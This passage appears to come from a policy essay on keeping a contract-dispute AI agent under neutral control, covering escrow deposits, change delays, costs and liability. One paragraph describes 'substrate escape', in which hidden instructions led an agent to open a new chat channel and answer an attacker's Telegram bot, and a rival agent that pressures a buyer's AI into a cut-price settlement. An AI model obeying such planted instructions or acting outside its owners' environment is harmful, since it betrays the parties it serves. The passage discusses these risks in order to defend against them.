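A neutral host controls the agent but not the supplier it represents. The supplier could still relabel a costly dispute as a billing error so that it never reaches the agent, refuse to pay after a ruling, or raise its prices while the agent stays fair.

The contract can make some of these moves expensive by requiring both sides to deposit money with the host, which can then pay out on each ruling without asking the supplier. Four weeks of disputes, averaging $2,000 each, come to about $160,000. A supplier that disagreed with a ruling would have to go to the arbitrator to get its money back. The parties could delay each payment briefly so that someone can catch an obvious error, similar to the clearance periods that Reid and colleagues recommend for transactions between agents. A fixed deposit would not cover a lost shipment worth several times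 as much.

The supplier could also run a second agent, for example to email the buyer and propose a quick settlement at 60 percent. If the buyer uses its own AI agent, that agent might accept. Reid and colleagues use the term "substrate escape" for inducing an agent to act outside the environment its owners govern. They cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, in which hidden instructions made an agent open a new chat channel and respond to messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. The buyer can protect itself by restricting its agent to the host's address and treating any settlement reached elsewhere as void.

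A state could secretly run a second system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue signed receipts for their work, which could show that particular chips did no AI work in a given month. But the receipts would cover only chips the state has declared, and its generals could overrule the announced response without using any chips.

### The principal's objections

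A supplier may refuse to show its prompt and weights to outsiders. It can withhold them from the buyer under every arrangement, since the buyer needs only hashes and test results. A sealed deposit limits exposure further, because the escrow agent opens the files only at intake and in a dispute. Having a host hold the evidence also gives the supplier some protection, because when an innocent server change raises an alarm, the supplier can use the host's log to clear itself in a day.

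Suppliers who object that seven days is too long to wait when prices or laws change can put anything that changes often into a table the buyer can read, and leave the agent's instructions alone. For other changes, the delay is part of what the buyer is paying for, because the supplier got a long contract by promising not to change the agent at will. A supplier that wants that freedom can sell without the promise, probably at a lower price.

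The cost is modest for this contract. Codekeeper's more expensive plan would cost about $25,000 over two years, or 0.6 percent of the roughly $4.2 million in dispute costs that the agent will divide. The host would charge extra for running the agent and for emergency cover. For a small shop whose agent negotiates $50 orders, even the cheapest plan would probably cost more than anyone could gain by cheating.

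Liability is harder to resolve. If the hosted agent makes a ruinous ruling, the supplier will say it couldn't correct the agent in time, and the host will say it only ran the files it was given. O'Hare warns that a body asked to approve changes may decline because of the liability. Chandra and colleagues suggest capping the deployer's liability as long as it operates within the authorized limits, which would give a supplier a reason to accept outside control. They doubt that a commercial platform would otherwise volunteer for their system, and expect adoption mainly where a regulator requires it, where customers run the service, or as a safeguard inside an AI laboratory. A large enough buyer could also get a supplier to agree.
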